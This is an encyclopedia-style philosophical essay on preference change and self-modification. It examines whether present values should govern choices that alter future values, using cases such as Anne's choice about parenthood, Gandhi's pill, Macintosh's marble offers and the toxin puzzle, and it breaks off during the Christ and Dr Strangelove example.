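# Preference Change and Self-Modification: Should Present Values Govern Choices That Alter Future Values?

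## What it means for a person's values to change

Preference change is a change in what someone wants or how strongly they want it. Much of it causes no trouble. People go off foods, drop hobbies or switch political parties, and they act on whatever they want at the time. Problems arise when someone foresees the change, and they are worse when that person's own choice would cause it. A person deciding whether to become a parent, emigrate or take a mind-altering drug has to weigh the options by some set of values, and one of the options would replace that set. Which values should govern the choice is a question for decision theory, the study of rational choice. It is also a question for ethics, because the person who lives with the result may see things very differently from the person who chose.

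### Anne's choice

Anne and John have been together for years and have long dreamed of starting a family. At the moment, though, Anne would rather go on travelling the world with him. She also thinks it quite likely that if she had a baby she would come to prefer settling down with the child. Her past self, her present self and the mother she would become rate the two lives like this:

| | Settling down with a child | Travelling |
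|---|---|---|
| Past Anne | 2 | 1 |
| Present Anne | 1 | 2 |
| Anne as a mother | 2 | 1 |

The mother in the last row exists only if Anne has the child. If Anne goes travelling instead, she might keep her taste for travel or lose it anyway. For simplicity, we assume she keeps it.

A preference is a ranking of one possibility over another that guides choice. Here the word means a state of mind that can explain why Anne picks what she does, though some economists use it only as shorthand for what people pick. "Values" are the preferences a person cares about for their own sake. A utility function uses numbers to represent how strongly a person wants each outcome at a given time. Each row of the table is a small utility function.

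*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) compares utilities to temperatures. Celsius and Fahrenheit give different figures for the same temperature, and you can likewise double all of a person's utilities and add one without changing what they represent. So the table doesn't show that present Anne wants travel "twice as much" as a child, or that the mother wants her settled life exactly as much as present Anne wants her travels. Averaging the rows requires the further assumption that they share a scale.

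Because outcomes are rarely certain, decision theorists compare acts by their expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose Anne can settle down for sure if she chooses to, but her travel plans have only a 75% chance of working out. If they fail, she will be at home with neither trip nor child, which all her selves rate at 0. By her present utilities, travelling has an expected utility of 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 = 1.5, compared with 1 for settling down. By the mother's utilities, travelling has an expected utility of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75, compared with 2 for settling down. The probabilities are the same in both calculations, so the ranking reverses only because the utilities differ.

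### New wants and new facts

A fundamental preference change is a change in what someone wants for its own sake. Other preferences can change just because someone learns a new fact. If Anne is offered a choice between two lottery tickets, she will not care which one she gets, but if she learns that the left one has won, she will want it badly. She now ranks the tickets differently because she knows which one will get her the money she already wanted.

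When the baby arrives, Anne's basic wants change, because she comes to want its company and its flourishing for their own sake. Her case could instead have been like the lottery. If she had wanted John's happiness above all and learned that he was miserable on the road, she might have started ranking the settled life first without any of her basic wants changing.

Information can also cause a fundamental change in values without justifying it. Suppose a sociable person learns from a letter that someone they loved has died, and afterwards no longer cares for company. Nothing they already wanted, combined with the news, gives them a reason to be indifferent to company. To tell whether a change is fundamental, we therefore have to ask whether the new fact, together with what the person already wanted, would justify the new ranking, not just whether they learned something.

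People seem to want some things purely for their own sake, even though most wants depend on beliefs and other wants. Someone who loves the smell of old books may be able to explain how a childhood experience caused the liking, without wanting the smell as a means to anything else.

People also have preferences about their preferences. Pettigrew's character Giang values seriousness in everything he reads, watches and discusses, and sees no point in frivolity. That is a first-order preference, a preference about how the world goes. But he would like to value frivolity a little more, which is a higher-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have. Similarly, Anne could want to travel and also want to be the sort of person who would rather have a child. There can be more than two levels. A person might enjoy reality television, wish they preferred Handel, and dislike the snobbery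 in that wish.

### How values change

Changes in values differ in speed, duration and whether the person chose them. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, gives examples of several combinations. The political drift from left to right that the playwright Alan Bennett called a "dreary safari" is gradual and lasting, and no particular event causes it. A diagnosis of serious illness can change what someone cares about abruptly and permanently, without their choosing it. Choosing to become a parent also brings an abrupt and lasting change. Edna Ullmann-Margalit called such choices "big decisions", and L. A. Paul calls the experiences they lead to transformative. A recruit who values self-direction may join the police knowing that officers nearly always come to value conformity more, in which case the change is chosen but gradual. Emigration probably works in a similar way. *Choosing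 for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), a short essay with the same title as Pettigrew's book, cites research by the psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that migrants' values move towards those of the society around them.

Brief changes are mostly cases of temptation. For example, someone wants to spend five minutes on social media before logging on, wants thirty once online, and after logging off again thinks five would have been best.

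How long a preference lasts affects whether people sympathize with it. In the temptation case, it is easy to side against the thirty-minute preference because the person considers it a mistake both before and after. Anne's table shows the same pattern, since her past self and a possible future self both prefer the settled life, while her present self wants to travel. Yet hardly anyone would call her wish to travel a temptation for that reason. The wish may last for years, she may fully endorse it, and the later self who disagrees with it will exist only if she acts against it. So the number of selves on each side cannot be the only thing that matters.

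Self-modification is the deliberate alteration of one's own values, or of the processes that produce them. It is only one kind of chosen change, because a person can also choose something that they know will change their values without aiming at that change. The police recruit foresees that the job will change them but may simply want the job. Giang has a friend, Gail, who strikes the balance he admires, and he expects that his preferences would drift towards hers if they spent more time together. If he seeks her out for that reason, he is modifying himself, even though the method is ordinary. Anne's choice could be of either kind. She might have a child because she was persuaded to try family life, with the change in her values as a known side effect, or she might have one in order to become someone who wants family life. The line is blurry, but for much of what follows it does not matter,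 since foreseen and intended changes both raise the problem of which values to use. Installing an app that cuts off social media after five minutes is not self-modification, because it limits what the person can do later without changing what they want.

### What expected utility theory leaves open

In symbols, the expected utility of an act *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* if *a*) × U(*a* and *s*),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*, P is the chooser's degree of belief and U is their utility function. A rational chooser picks an act for which this total is highest. There is no date on the U. With only one utility function in play, none is needed. Anne has three, and the formula works equally well with any of them. It yields "travel" when she puts in her present utilities and "settle down" when she puts in the mother's, and nothing in the arithmetic picks between them.

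Beliefs change too, but there is at least a standard procedure for revising them. When Anne gets new evidence, she updates her probabilities on it, so the later ones rest on everything the earlier ones did plus the new evidence. Anne's utilities as a mother also come later than her present ones, but that doesn't make them better informed about what is worth wanting, or at least someone would have to argue that it does.

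The philosopher Sarah Moss objected to this setup, arguing that a person's present utilities already cover everything they care about now, including how much regard they have for what they will want later. If so, Anne has one utility function to decide with and there is no puzzle. Pettigrew replies that this depends on what utilities are. Constructivists take a person's ranking of possible acts as basic and treat utilities as a summary of it, so Anne's utilities already include any regard she has for her later self. Realists, including Pettigrew, take degrees of desire as basic and think that rankings of acts result from them. On the realist view, Anne has *local* utilities, which record how much she wants each life at a given time, and she still has to choose which *decision-making* utilities to use.

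The constructivist's answer seems correct, but it won't help Anne much. She can accept that her final ranking will include whatever weight she gives to the mother's wants and still ask how much weight that should be. She can't settle that question with a theory that starts from her final ranking. One can add a principle that only present wants count, but that is a substantive view about rational choice and needs its own defence.

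### Could the underlying tastes stay the same?

Anne would have no problem if she had a single utility function all her life and only seemed to have three. The economists Stigler and Becker, in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), proposed something similar about people in general, that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". They offered this as a working hypothesis, to be judged by how much behaviour it explains.

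In their model, people ultimately want underlying "commodities", such as music appreciation or social distinction, rather than the goods they buy. They produce these commodities by combining purchased goods with their own time and skill. Tastes for the commodities stay fixed while the cost of producing them changes. Someone who listens to a lot of music trains their ear, gets more appreciation out of each hour, and so consumes more of it, without liking it any better. With heroin, each dose makes later euphoria harder to produce. If the demand for euphoria barely falls as its cost rises, the user takes more of the drug while getting less euphoria from it.

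Pettigrew illustrates the same thought with a person who at twenty prefers a rollercoaster to a vintage steam train and at ninety prefers the train. Perhaps they wanted physical pleasure all along, and the rollercoaster that once gave them a rush now makes them feel sick and faint. If so, a twenty-year-old booking a treat for their ninetieth birthday should book the train. Pettigrew's brother jokingly makes the mistake of judging a future experience by his present tastes when he refuses to learn to like broccoli because he would then eat it, and he hates it.

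The thesis is very plausible for treats and vegetables, and Pettigrew accepts it there. In Anne's case, it is harder to identify what corresponds to physical pleasure. It might be closeness to other people, which she gets now from travelling with John and would later get from a child. But the mother in the example wants her child to flourish for the child's own sake, not as a means to closeness. Present Anne doesn't have that want, so the change can't consist merely in her finding an easier way to satisfy it.

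A more general candidate is that Anne always wants to get whatever she prefers at the time. Pettigrew points out that this yields a rule, although it seems to bring the changing preferences back in. Each moment of a life gets a score for how far it gives Anne what she prefers at that moment, and the life's total is the sum of those scores. Over the thirty years after the choice, with one score a year, the settled life gets 30 × 2 = 60 by the preferences Anne would have as a mother. The travelling life also gets 60, by the preferences she would have if she still loved to travel. If the mother's rating were 2.1 instead of 2, the settled life would get 63, and the rule would require Anne to have the child. Her present rating of that life, the 1 in the table, is not part of the sum, so it could be far lower without changing the result.

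Pettigrew's main complaint, and a good one, is that the rule makes it too easy to trade one's values away, since it allows any change that makes them a little easier to satisfy. He also thinks the rule gives too much weight to satisfaction in the moment. He imagines a writer who badly wants to have written a novel, takes no joy in writing one, and expects to stop caring once it is finished. She never gets what she prefers at the time, so the rule counts against writing the book, even though it is hardly irrational to work towards something one wants.

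The thesis is also weak as a claim about how people behave. Heroin acts on the nervous system that carries a person's preferences, and pregnancy and growing up plausibly do too, so it would be surprising if none of them ever altered a basic want. Fitting a model with fixed tastes to the behaviour proves little, because a long enough list of hidden commodities will fit almost anything. Stigler and Becker could fairly answer that a model with changing tastes will fit anything too; they call the appeal to unstable tastes a "convenient crutch" for economists whose analysis has run out. Their hypothesis is still useful for checking whether Anne will want something new or will only get what she already wants from a new source.

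### Three questions about one change

If Anne's values really would change, we might ask three questions, and answering one may not answer the others.

*Which values should rank the options?* This is Anne's own question as she decides, and the calculations above show how much hangs on it.

Another of Pettigrew's characters, Fernando, can sign an irrevocable agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity once he retires. He wants this now, but expects that by then he would rather leave the money to his children. Even if his present values are the right ones for ranking the options, the retired Fernando might still object that his younger self gave away part of his income. According to the essay in Open for Debate, a present self has something like a moral duty to consider the later selves its decisions affect, and perhaps also the earlier selves who made sacrifices for it.

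*Was the process of change acceptable?* Anne might come to want a child because she spent a happy summer looking after her niece, or because her relatives wore her down over several months. Her ratings could end up at 2 and 1 either way. Many people would object to the relatives' pressure even if Anne did not object after her values had changed.

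## Should present values alone decide?

The simplest answer to Anne's question is that she should go by what she wants now. She wants to travel, so she should travel, and the fact that she would feel differently as a mother matters only if she already cares about it. On this present-preference view, only the values someone holds when choosing should decide the choice, even if the choice will change them.

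The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs defends this view against Pettigrew. He thinks changing values never posed a problem for decision theory, because a rational person maximises expected utility by the probabilities and utilities they have at the time. Anne's later utilities therefore don't enter the calculation. Even if the mother rated the settled life at 200 instead of 2, travelling would still come out ahead, 1.5 to 1. Isaacs even accepts that if a later self will want the opposite of what the present self wants, the present self should stop it from getting its way. He also suggests that life-changing experiences are a topic for ethics, not a problem for decision theory, so someone can still think Anne owes the mother something, but as a moral matter.

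Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, contrasts a very similar position, the present-aim theory, with the self-interest theory. Self-interest theorists think each person should try to make their own life go as well as possible for them, giving equal weight to every part of their future. Present-aim theorists think each person should do whatever best fulfils the aims they have now. Suppose the best life for Anne is the one that best fulfils her desires over her whole life. A self-interest theorist must then count the desires she would have over thirty years as a mother, while a present-aim theorist counts them only if Anne cares about them now. The present-aim theory isn't a form of selfishness, since a person's present aims can include a cause for which they would give up their own happiness.

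Parfit treats the present-aim theory as a family of theories. The simplest version takes a person's aims as they are. On the critical version, which he prefers, some desires are irrational and others may be rationally required. If everyone were rationally required to care now about their whole future, a present-aim theorist could give Anne the same advice as a self-interest theorist. The present-preference view has no such requirement.

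### The argument, premise by premise

The case for the view is short:

1. A rational choice serves the ends that the chooser has.
2. An end that the chooser will have later is not yet one of their ends.
3. So the chooser should judge a change in their own values by the ends they have now.

The first premise describes ordinary reasoning from ends to means. Macintosh (1993), in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, holds that rational agents must always choose from the values they have, because those values define everything they care about when choosing. Some philosophers deny that rational choice is only about means to ends. A more immediate difficulty is that "the ends that the chooser has" could mean the ends Anne has today or the ends she has over her life. A self-interest theorist can accept the premise in the second sense and still reject the conclusion.

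So the argument depends mostly on the second premise. Nobody disputes it in the sense that Anne doesn't yet want to settle down. The disagreement is about whether a want has to exist now to give her a reason now.

Macintosh argues that present values alone should decide. In his example, he now wants to spend everything he has on films, but at fifty he will wish he had saved the money and bought a house. He can't do both. If his present and later preferences both had to guide the choice, he would have to choose as if he preferred the films to the house and also the house to the films, and nobody can maximise on preferences like that.

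This argument seems too quick. It would work if we had only two opposed rankings, but someone who gives weight to both selves can add up how strongly each wants each option, as a couple might when they disagree about a holiday. This gives one consistent ranking, provided we can compare the strengths. Macintosh's better challenge is to ask why it should matter to him now that he will later get something he doesn't now care about. The best-known reply is Thomas Nagel's, that ignoring a later self's reasons means treating that self as less real.

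Parfit offers a different kind of support in Part Two of his book (1984), where he argues that self-interest theorists can be attacked from two sides, because they think it matters a great deal who receives a benefit and not at all when they receive it. Suppose a self-interest theorist tells Macintosh that it is irrational to ignore a desire just because he will have it later. A moralist can then ask the theorist why it isn't equally irrational to ignore a desire just because someone else has it. If the theorist replies that other people's desires are not his, Macintosh can reply that the desires he will have at fifty are not his now.

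This is a serious problem for the self-interest theory, but it doesn't by itself establish the present-preference view. Someone convinced that the middle position is unstable could count either only their own present wants or everybody's.

### Gandhi and the pill

A well-known thought experiment makes the view look much more attractive. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. He knows what the pill does and expects that he would act on that desire if he took it. He doesn't want anyone to die, so he refuses.

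Suppose a pill would make Gandhi want to kill, and that after taking it he would kill ten people. Let each killing have a utility of −1 by his present values and +1 by the values the pill would give him. Taking the pill is then worth −10 by his present values and +10 by his later ones, while refusing it is worth 0. If his later values decided the matter, he should take the pill, but hardly anyone thinks he should.

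Gandhi refuses the pill because the killings it would lead to are bad by his present values, not because he wants to protect those values. We can see this by separating the change in his values from the killings. Suppose first that the pill works but also leaves him unconscious for the rest of his life, so he never harms anyone. His wish that nobody be killed then gives him no reason to refuse. He has other reasons, such as wanting to stay conscious, and he might hate the thought of being someone who wants to kill, but those are further things he values now. Next, suppose a different pill leaves his values alone but makes him kill ten people in his sleep. Taking it is still worth −10, and he should refuse it for the same reason he refuses the original pill.

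The forum user erratio asks about harder versions, including one where a serial killer is hiding under Gandhi's bed and the pill would give Gandhi a chance of saving his own life. Suppose the intruder will murder five people unless Gandhi kills him. If Gandhi simply wants as few killings as possible, he should take the pill if it would make him kill the intruder and nobody else, because one killing is better than five. Present values can therefore sometimes justify their own removal. If Gandhi cannot accept killing anyone himself, he should still refuse. In both cases, the answer depends on what he now thinks about killing, not on the fact that he would approve afterwards.

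Gandhi would be going by a value that he won't hold when the killings happen, but people do this all the time. In Macintosh's example, a parent buys life insurance so that their family won't be poor after the parent dies and no longer wants anything. The purchase makes sense, so a want can give someone a reason to arrange things for a time when they no longer have that want.

Still, I think the pill persuades people partly because they share Gandhi's values. Consider a man who enjoys killing and has no wish to stop, and suppose someone offers him a pill that would make him gentle. By his present values he should refuse it, for exactly the reason Gandhi should refuse his. Most of us would want him to take it. A defender of the view can reply that the killer's refusal is wicked but not irrational, which fits with Isaacs's separation of ethics from decision theory. That reply is consistent.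 It does mean that some of the force of Gandhi's example comes from our moral agreement with him, and we shouldn't credit all of it to the rule that present values decide. (A long series of weak pills, each of which changed him only slightly, would raise further problems.)

### Judging by present values without preserving them

When Gandhi judges the pill by his present values, he keeps them, but in other cases a person's present values may favor changing them. The outcome of a choice includes what the chooser will be like afterwards, and a person can have present preferences about that.

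For example, Giang wishes he valued frivolity a little more. Suppose an evening of jokes with his friend Gail has a utility of -1 for him because he now prefers seriousness, while becoming slightly more like her has a utility of 3. He should go, because the net utility is 2. Both numbers come from his present utilities, so he is using those utilities to decide to change them.

Someone may also want their later wishes met, whatever those turn out to be. People who save for retirement often have no particular purchase in mind. They want their older self to be able to spend the money on whatever it then likes. On the present-preference view, this is a present want like any other. It usually has limits, since few people would want to help their older self commit murder.

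The distinction changes what the view implies for Aneri, another of Pettigrew's characters, who must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer for the local council. She currently values conformity a little more than self-direction. The conservation job leaves some room for self-direction and would suit her well as she is. The police job leaves very little, but she would probably come to value conformity more if she took it. It would then suit her very slightly better than the conservation job suits her now.

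If Aneri wants some self-direction in her life for its own sake, she should take the conservation job, even though she would be content in the police. If she wants a job that suits whoever she turns out to be, she should join the police. So to work out what the view implies, we need to know what she now wants for the person she would become, not just that her values would change.

This may not cover every case of wanting to grow. Agnes Callard calls it aspiration when people try to acquire a value they don't yet properly have. Someone who finds opera dull, for example, might take a course in it because they suspect they are missing something. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book on aspiration, Callard holds that such a project can be rational without being the best way to satisfy the person's current preferences, and that a theory of choice confined to a single moment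 can't explain why.

A present-preference theorist would say that the student already wants to become someone who appreciates opera. That want may get them to the first class. But if it is weak and the course is long, they may have a stronger desire for a free evening at home, and might still persist because they are gradually coming to see what is good about opera. The theorist can judge each week's choice by what the student wants then, which would justify attending each week if the want grew fast enough. But this would not justify the project from the start, when the student can't yet feel its main appeal, and Callard thinks taking on such a project can be rational too.

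### Does adding later wishes count them twice?

Sarah Moss points out that a person's present utilities already include any regard they have for their later wants. Someone who defends using present values alone can therefore reply that adding the later self's preferences to the calculation would count them twice.

Macintosh's choice between films and a house shows how this could happen. The numbers are invented and assume a common scale. Suppose he now rates the films at 4 and the house at 1, leaving his later self aside. At fifty he will rate the films at 0 and the house at 4. He also cares about his later self and gives its ratings half weight.

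| | Films | House |
|---|---|---|
| Present wants alone | 4 | 1 |
| With half weight on the later wants | 4 | 3 |
| With the later wants added again at half weight | 4 | 5 |

He should spend the money on films if his later wants are counted once. If they are counted twice, he should buy the house, although he has no new reason to buy it. So the complaint is right about this procedure. Anyone who wants to combine the two selves' values has to start from the first row, before the present self has made any allowance for the later one.

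But the reply only works if the present self has already allowed for his later wants. Suppose he doesn't care at all about what he will want at fifty, or even resents his older self for giving up on cinema. Then his final ratings are just 4 and 1. Adding the later wants at half weight would give 4 and 3, and at full weight 4 and 5. Either way they would be counted only once, and leaving them out would ignore them entirely.

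A defender could say that a decent person's present preferences would include some regard for the later self. I agree, but that is a claim about which preferences someone ought to have. If reason requires this regard, the defender is moving towards the critical version of Parfit's theory. If only morality requires it, the defender still has to say what a rational person without it should do.

Viganò (2023) argues in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves* that the present self can control the later one only because of the direction of time, and that this doesn't morally justify overriding the later self. On this view, the man who resents his older self can't defend himself by pointing out that he chooses first. But a present-preference theorist can accept that the man is treating his older self badly and still maintain that he isn't choosing irrationally, given what he wants.

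### Does the view confine people to their current outlook?

Pettigrew's post on OUPblog, which contains a well-known complaint about parochialism, begins with two offers. The first is a year's pass to Disney World that becomes valid when he turns eighty. He loves the place now but expects to care little for it by then, and he thinks that if only his present values counted, he would pay a high price for a pass he wouldn't enjoy. The second is an unchangeable will that leaves everything to an effective health charity. He might well drift to the political right as he ages, but he abhors the views he would then hold and doesn't want to give them full weight.

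One compromise is to give a future self less weight the further its values are from one's present values. Pettigrew objects that he would then never make a choice that he expected to change his values very much, and would be "stuck in a small circle of my current values". He is objecting to the compromise, but his objection seems to apply even more strongly to letting present values alone decide, which gives those distant selves no weight.

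The Disney World case is easier for the present-preference view because it resembles booking the ninetieth-birthday treat. If he now wants to enjoy himself at eighty, the pass is worth little to him. He would pay a high price only if he wanted to go on the rides at eighty whether or not he liked them then, which would be a strange thing to want. The will is different because he wants the charity to have the money for the sake of the people it helps, whatever he enjoys later. The view implies that he should sign the will, which seems reasonable.

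The charge of confinement is harder to answer. Someone who is curious about other ways of living, or bored with their own, can have strong present reasons to change, which answers the charge for people like Giang. But Pettigrew says he considers many ways of valuing things perfectly reasonable even though they differ greatly from his own. Someone can think a monk's life is reasonable and have no wish to lead it. The present-preference view gives such a person no reason to move towards the monk's values, however good their life would then be.

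The defender can reply that if both outlooks are reasonable, a person who is content with their own makes no mistake by keeping it. I find this fairly convincing when the person merely turns down an invitation to change, but less so when they have to take precautions against changing. A left-wing student might expect that living in a certain town would slowly make him conservative. If the change would come from learning facts, he has some reason to welcome it, since facts help him pursue the ends he already has. But if he would simply absorb his neighbours' basic values, and present values alone decide, he has a reason to avoid the town, much as Gandhi has a reason to avoid the pill. Telling him that he is free to want to grow doesn't help, because he doesn't want to grow in that direction. So Pettigrew's charge is too strong as a claim about everyone who follows the view, but it is right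 about people who are satisfied with their values.

### When each self serves only itself

Successive selves who all follow the present-preference view can also end up worse off by their own standards. Suppose a woman cares about woodland when she is young and will care about free concerts when she is old. Each self cares about the total amount of its favoured good, whenever it comes about, and not about the other good. The young self, a trained musician living in a city, can either restore 2 acres of woodland or put on 3 concerts. The old self, who will own land but be out of practice, can either restore 3 acres or put on 2 concerts.

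| | Old self puts on concerts | Old self restores woodland |
|---|---|---|
| **Young self restores woodland** | 2 acres, 2 concerts | 5 acres, 0 concerts |
| **Young self puts on concerts** | 0 acres, 5 concerts | 3 acres, 3 concerts |

The young self gets 2 more acres by restoring woodland herself, whatever the old self is going to do. The old self likewise gets 2 more concerts by putting them on herself, whatever the young self has done. So each serves her own values, and the result is 2 acres and 2 concerts. If each had served the other's values, there would have been 3 of each, which both selves would prefer.

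This has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each make the better choice for themselves both do worse than if they had each made the other choice. Parfit calls the version within a single life an intertemporal dilemma. He also warns against assuming that a theory is false because it is self-defeating in some way. Sometimes this shows nothing, sometimes the theory needs extending, and sometimes we should revise or reject it.

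A defender can say that it shows nothing here, because neither self has made a mistake. Two acres of woodland is the most the young self can get, given what the old self will do. If the young self put on concerts while the old self still served only herself, there would be no woodland at all. Many philosophers accept that two rational strangers can do badly in a prisoner's dilemma, and the defender can say the same of two selves.

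I don't think the comparison with strangers is entirely fair. Strangers have separate lives, whereas this woman has one life and might reasonably expect a theory of rational choice to help her plan it. If she compared the two plans as wholes, she would prefer 3 and 3 to 2 and 2 by either set of values.

If they keep the view, the selves can't cooperate by bargaining as two people might, because the young self has already made her choice by the time the old self acts. The young self could sign a deed that forced the old self to restore woodland, but the old self couldn't bind her in return. A young self who cared only about woodland would then restore her own 2 acres as well, which would produce 5 acres and no concerts.

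Gratitude would work better. Suppose the old self will want to return her younger self's favors, so she will restore woodland if the young self put on concerts, and will put on concerts if not. The young self then gets 3 acres of woodland by putting on concerts and 2 by restoring woodland, so she should put on concerts even if she cares only about trees. Both selves would be following their present values, but the old self's values would have to include returning a favor to someone who wanted different things.

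Without gratitude, each self would have to give some weight to the other's values for their own sake. If the young self gives concerts a weight *w* and woodland 1 − *w*, putting on concerts is worth 3*w* to her and restoring woodland is worth 2(1 − *w*). She should put on concerts when *w* is above 0.4. By the same calculation, the old self should restore woodland when she gives it more than 0.4 of the weight. But on the present-preference view, a young self who cares only about woodland has no reason to give concerts any weight.

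## When present values recommend their own replacement

When one killing would prevent five, Gandhi's own wish for fewer killings can favour taking the pill. Macintosh thinks such situations are common, because wanting something often stops people from getting it. *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons* (Macintosh 2001) gives the example of a man who wants to be attractive to women but is unattractive because the wish shows. If women would ask him out once he stopped caring, the wish itself gives him a reason to drop it. His values are self-effacing, meaning they would be better served if he stopped having them.

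Anne wanted the winning lottery ticket because of what it would get her. The man who wants to be attractive has a different sort of reason, based on the effects of having a want.

Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, quotes an example from the philosopher Howard Sobel in which someone offers you a nickel now if you now intend to hand them a red pencil in five minutes. You keep the nickel whether or not you hand over the pencil, so the offer gives you a reason to intend the act but no reason to do it. Handing over a pencil is harmless, but the same kind of offer could involve an act you would hate.

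Macintosh's rule is that a set of preferences is rational to keep only if no other set would, by being held, be more likely to bring about what the first set aims at. Write EU<sub>P</sub>(have Q) for the expected utility, measured by preferences P, of having preferences Q. Then someone with preferences P may keep them only if

EU<sub>P</sub>(have P) ≥ EU<sub>P</sub>(have Q), for every alternative Q.

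The same P appears in both terms, so the person always judges a change by the preferences they have before it. This is the present-preference view, applied to choosing ends as well as means.

### Two offers of marbles

Suppose you want as many marbles as possible and have none. Your neighbour has plenty and is tired of guarding them from you. He offers you five if you will come to want exactly five, because then he could stop guarding the rest. If you decline, you get nothing. By your present wants, five marbles are better than none, so Macintosh thinks you should change what you want. You will also be content afterwards.

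In a nastier version, the neighbour will give you five marbles only if you come to hate marbles. By the time they arrive you won't want any, but he will force you to take them.

| What you come to want | Marbles you get | Value by your old wants | Value by your new wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as possible (no change) | 0 | 0 | no new wants |
| Exactly five | 5 | 5 | the best outcome |
| None, because you hate them | 5 | 5 | −5 |

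Macintosh's verdict is the same in both cases. Only the third column matters when you choose, and it shows five against nothing.

### Cooperation, deterrence and a glass of poison

The neighbour's offer is unrealistic, but philosophers have long argued about situations with the same structure. One is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player can see what the other values. Suppose you score 3 if you defect while the other player cooperates, 2 if you both cooperate, 1 if you both defect and 0 if you cooperate alone. The other player moves first, and will cooperate only if she can see that you would cooperate in return. If you care only about your score, you would defect after she cooperated, since 3 beats 2. She sees this and defects, so you defect too and score 1. If you came to care more about returning cooperation than about your score, you would both cooperate and you would score 2. That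 is an improvement by your old values, so by those values you should change them.

In the deterrence case, you lead a country that faces a nuclear attack, and you want as little harm as possible on either side. The enemy can read your character, so bluffing wouldn't work. Suppose the attack would cause 50 units of harm, and retaliating would cause another 50 without preventing any (figures adapted from Macintosh 1992, *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*). With your present values, you wouldn't retaliate, so the enemy attacks. If you came to want to retaliate, the chance of an attack would fall to 1%, and the expected harm would fall from 50 to 0.01 × 100 = 1. Your desire to minimize harm therefore gives you a reason to acquire a desire to retaliate, as long as the change would bring the chance of an attack below 50%.

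Macintosh wants the change to be as small as possible. The leader still hates harm in general and comes to favour it only when she is retaliating against an attacker whom her readiness had some chance of deterring. If she learns after the attack that the enemy had irrevocably decided to strike and no threat could have deterred him, her new preference gives her no reason to retaliate.

In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, someone offers you a million dollars tonight if by tonight you intend to drink a poison tomorrow. The poison would make you feel sick for a while but do nothing worse. You would get the money before the time came to drink and could keep it without drinking, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink when you know you will have no reason to. Macintosh's solution is to come to want to drink this one glass. The new desire is only for nausea that someone has paid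 you a million dollars to be willing to undergo. You then get the million and drink the poison the next day because you want to.

According to Macintosh, Kavka thought that a person could not simply start wanting such a thing, because their existing preferences give them no reason to drink. Kavka allowed that it might be rational to arrange the change indirectly, but he regarded this as arranging one's own corruption. Macintosh replies that a fully rational person's wants would change as soon as they saw the advantage, just as beliefs change in response to evidence.

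The comparison with belief seems to count against Macintosh. An offer of a thousand dollars for believing that it is raining is no evidence of rain, and the million in the toxin puzzle rewards you for wanting to drink the toxin without making the drink any better. Macintosh agrees that believing for money would be irrational, but he thinks wants are different because they can be judged only by the wants a person already has. Anyone who thinks that some things are worth wanting and others aren't will reject this, and will see the new want as a mistake even though it earns the million.

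His theory doesn't depend on automatic change, though. He also allows for change through hypnosis, conditioning, pills or the influence of new companions, and says that people who need these methods should subtract their cost. If a hypnotist charges $10,000 to make you want the poison, you still gain $990,000 for a day of nausea.

### Choosing to be frustrated

The marble-hater ends up with five marbles she detests. A critic can say that a rational person ought not to acquire wants she knows will go unsatisfied, or at least that nothing favours the change, since either her old want or her new one will be frustrated. Macintosh replies that her later frustration counts against the change only if judged by wants she doesn't have when she chooses. Nor is her new want irrational once she has it, because giving it up wouldn't make the marbles go away. If someone later offered to stop forcing more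 marbles on her once she wanted them, she should change again, but that wouldn't show that the first change was wrong.

This is at least consistent with the verdict on Gandhi, whose approval of the killings after taking the pill gave him no reason to take it. If later approval can't count in favour of a change, it is hard to see why later disapproval should count against one. A critic might answer that frustrated wants make a life worse, while creating extra wants in order to satisfy them doesn't make it better. That would explain the difference, but a present-preference theorist needn't accept it, because it is a claim about what is good for people regardless of what they now want.

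The second offer looks foolish partly because most of us care about more than marbles. Suppose you now rate avoiding a life among things you hate at 6. Becoming a marble-hater is then worth 5 − 6 = −1, so by Macintosh's own rule you should refuse. He gets the opposite result only for a person with no such concern, and he thinks reason doesn't require everyone to have it.

### Satisfying a want after it has gone

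The marble-hater case also raises a different worry. She no longer wants the marbles when they arrive, so perhaps their arrival satisfies no desire. If so, she can't have served her old desire by getting rid of it.

Macintosh's answer goes back to the parent who buys life insurance. If wanting something always included wanting to still want it when it happened, the parent would want to be dead and also to be alive to go on wanting the family's security. No action could bring that about, so nobody could rationally buy the policy for their family's sake. Buying it for peace of mind now would still depend on wanting the family to be secure later, because the thought that they won't be poor only comforts someone who wants that.

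Macintosh therefore separates satisfying a want from benefiting the person who had it. Suppose a man inherits his uncle's baseball cards, which he longed for as a child and no longer cares about. The inheritance satisfies the child's want but leaves the man no better off. Macintosh thinks rational choice aims to satisfy present wants, whether or not the chooser will be around, or still interested, when they are satisfied. Under the rival theories he considers, people should aim to get things while they want them. One theory counts all the wants a person will have over a lifetime, and the other counts only present wants that will last. Both imply that it is irrational for a parent to buy life insurance purely for what happens after the parent's death, and he takes this to refute them.

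Some wants, though, are for an experience that a person can have only if she still cares, and Macintosh accepts that nobody can satisfy those wants by giving them up. If the collector wants to enjoy a collection, five marbles that she will hate are worth nothing to her even now, so the second offer gives her no reason to change. The offer gives a reason to change only to someone who wants to own marbles whether or not she will like them.

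The marble-hater's case also differs from life insurance. The dead parent has no new wants for the policy to frustrate, while the marble-hater is alive and resents what her earlier self did. The insurance case therefore shows that she can serve a want by losing it, but it doesn't help Macintosh answer the complaint that she has made herself miserable.

### Christ and Dr Strangelove

Perhaps a person who changes their values enough is no longer there to benefit. If people *are* their current preferences, giving up a preference ends the person who had it. That would ruin the marble deal, because the original collector wants to have marbles and can't have any if she no longer exists.

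Macintosh illustrates the problem by imagining Christ in charge of deterrence. Christ loves people and wants as little harm as possible, but to deter the enemy he would have to acquire the values of Dr Strangelove, whom Macintosh describes as loving violence when provoked. It may seem that anyone with those values isn't Christ.

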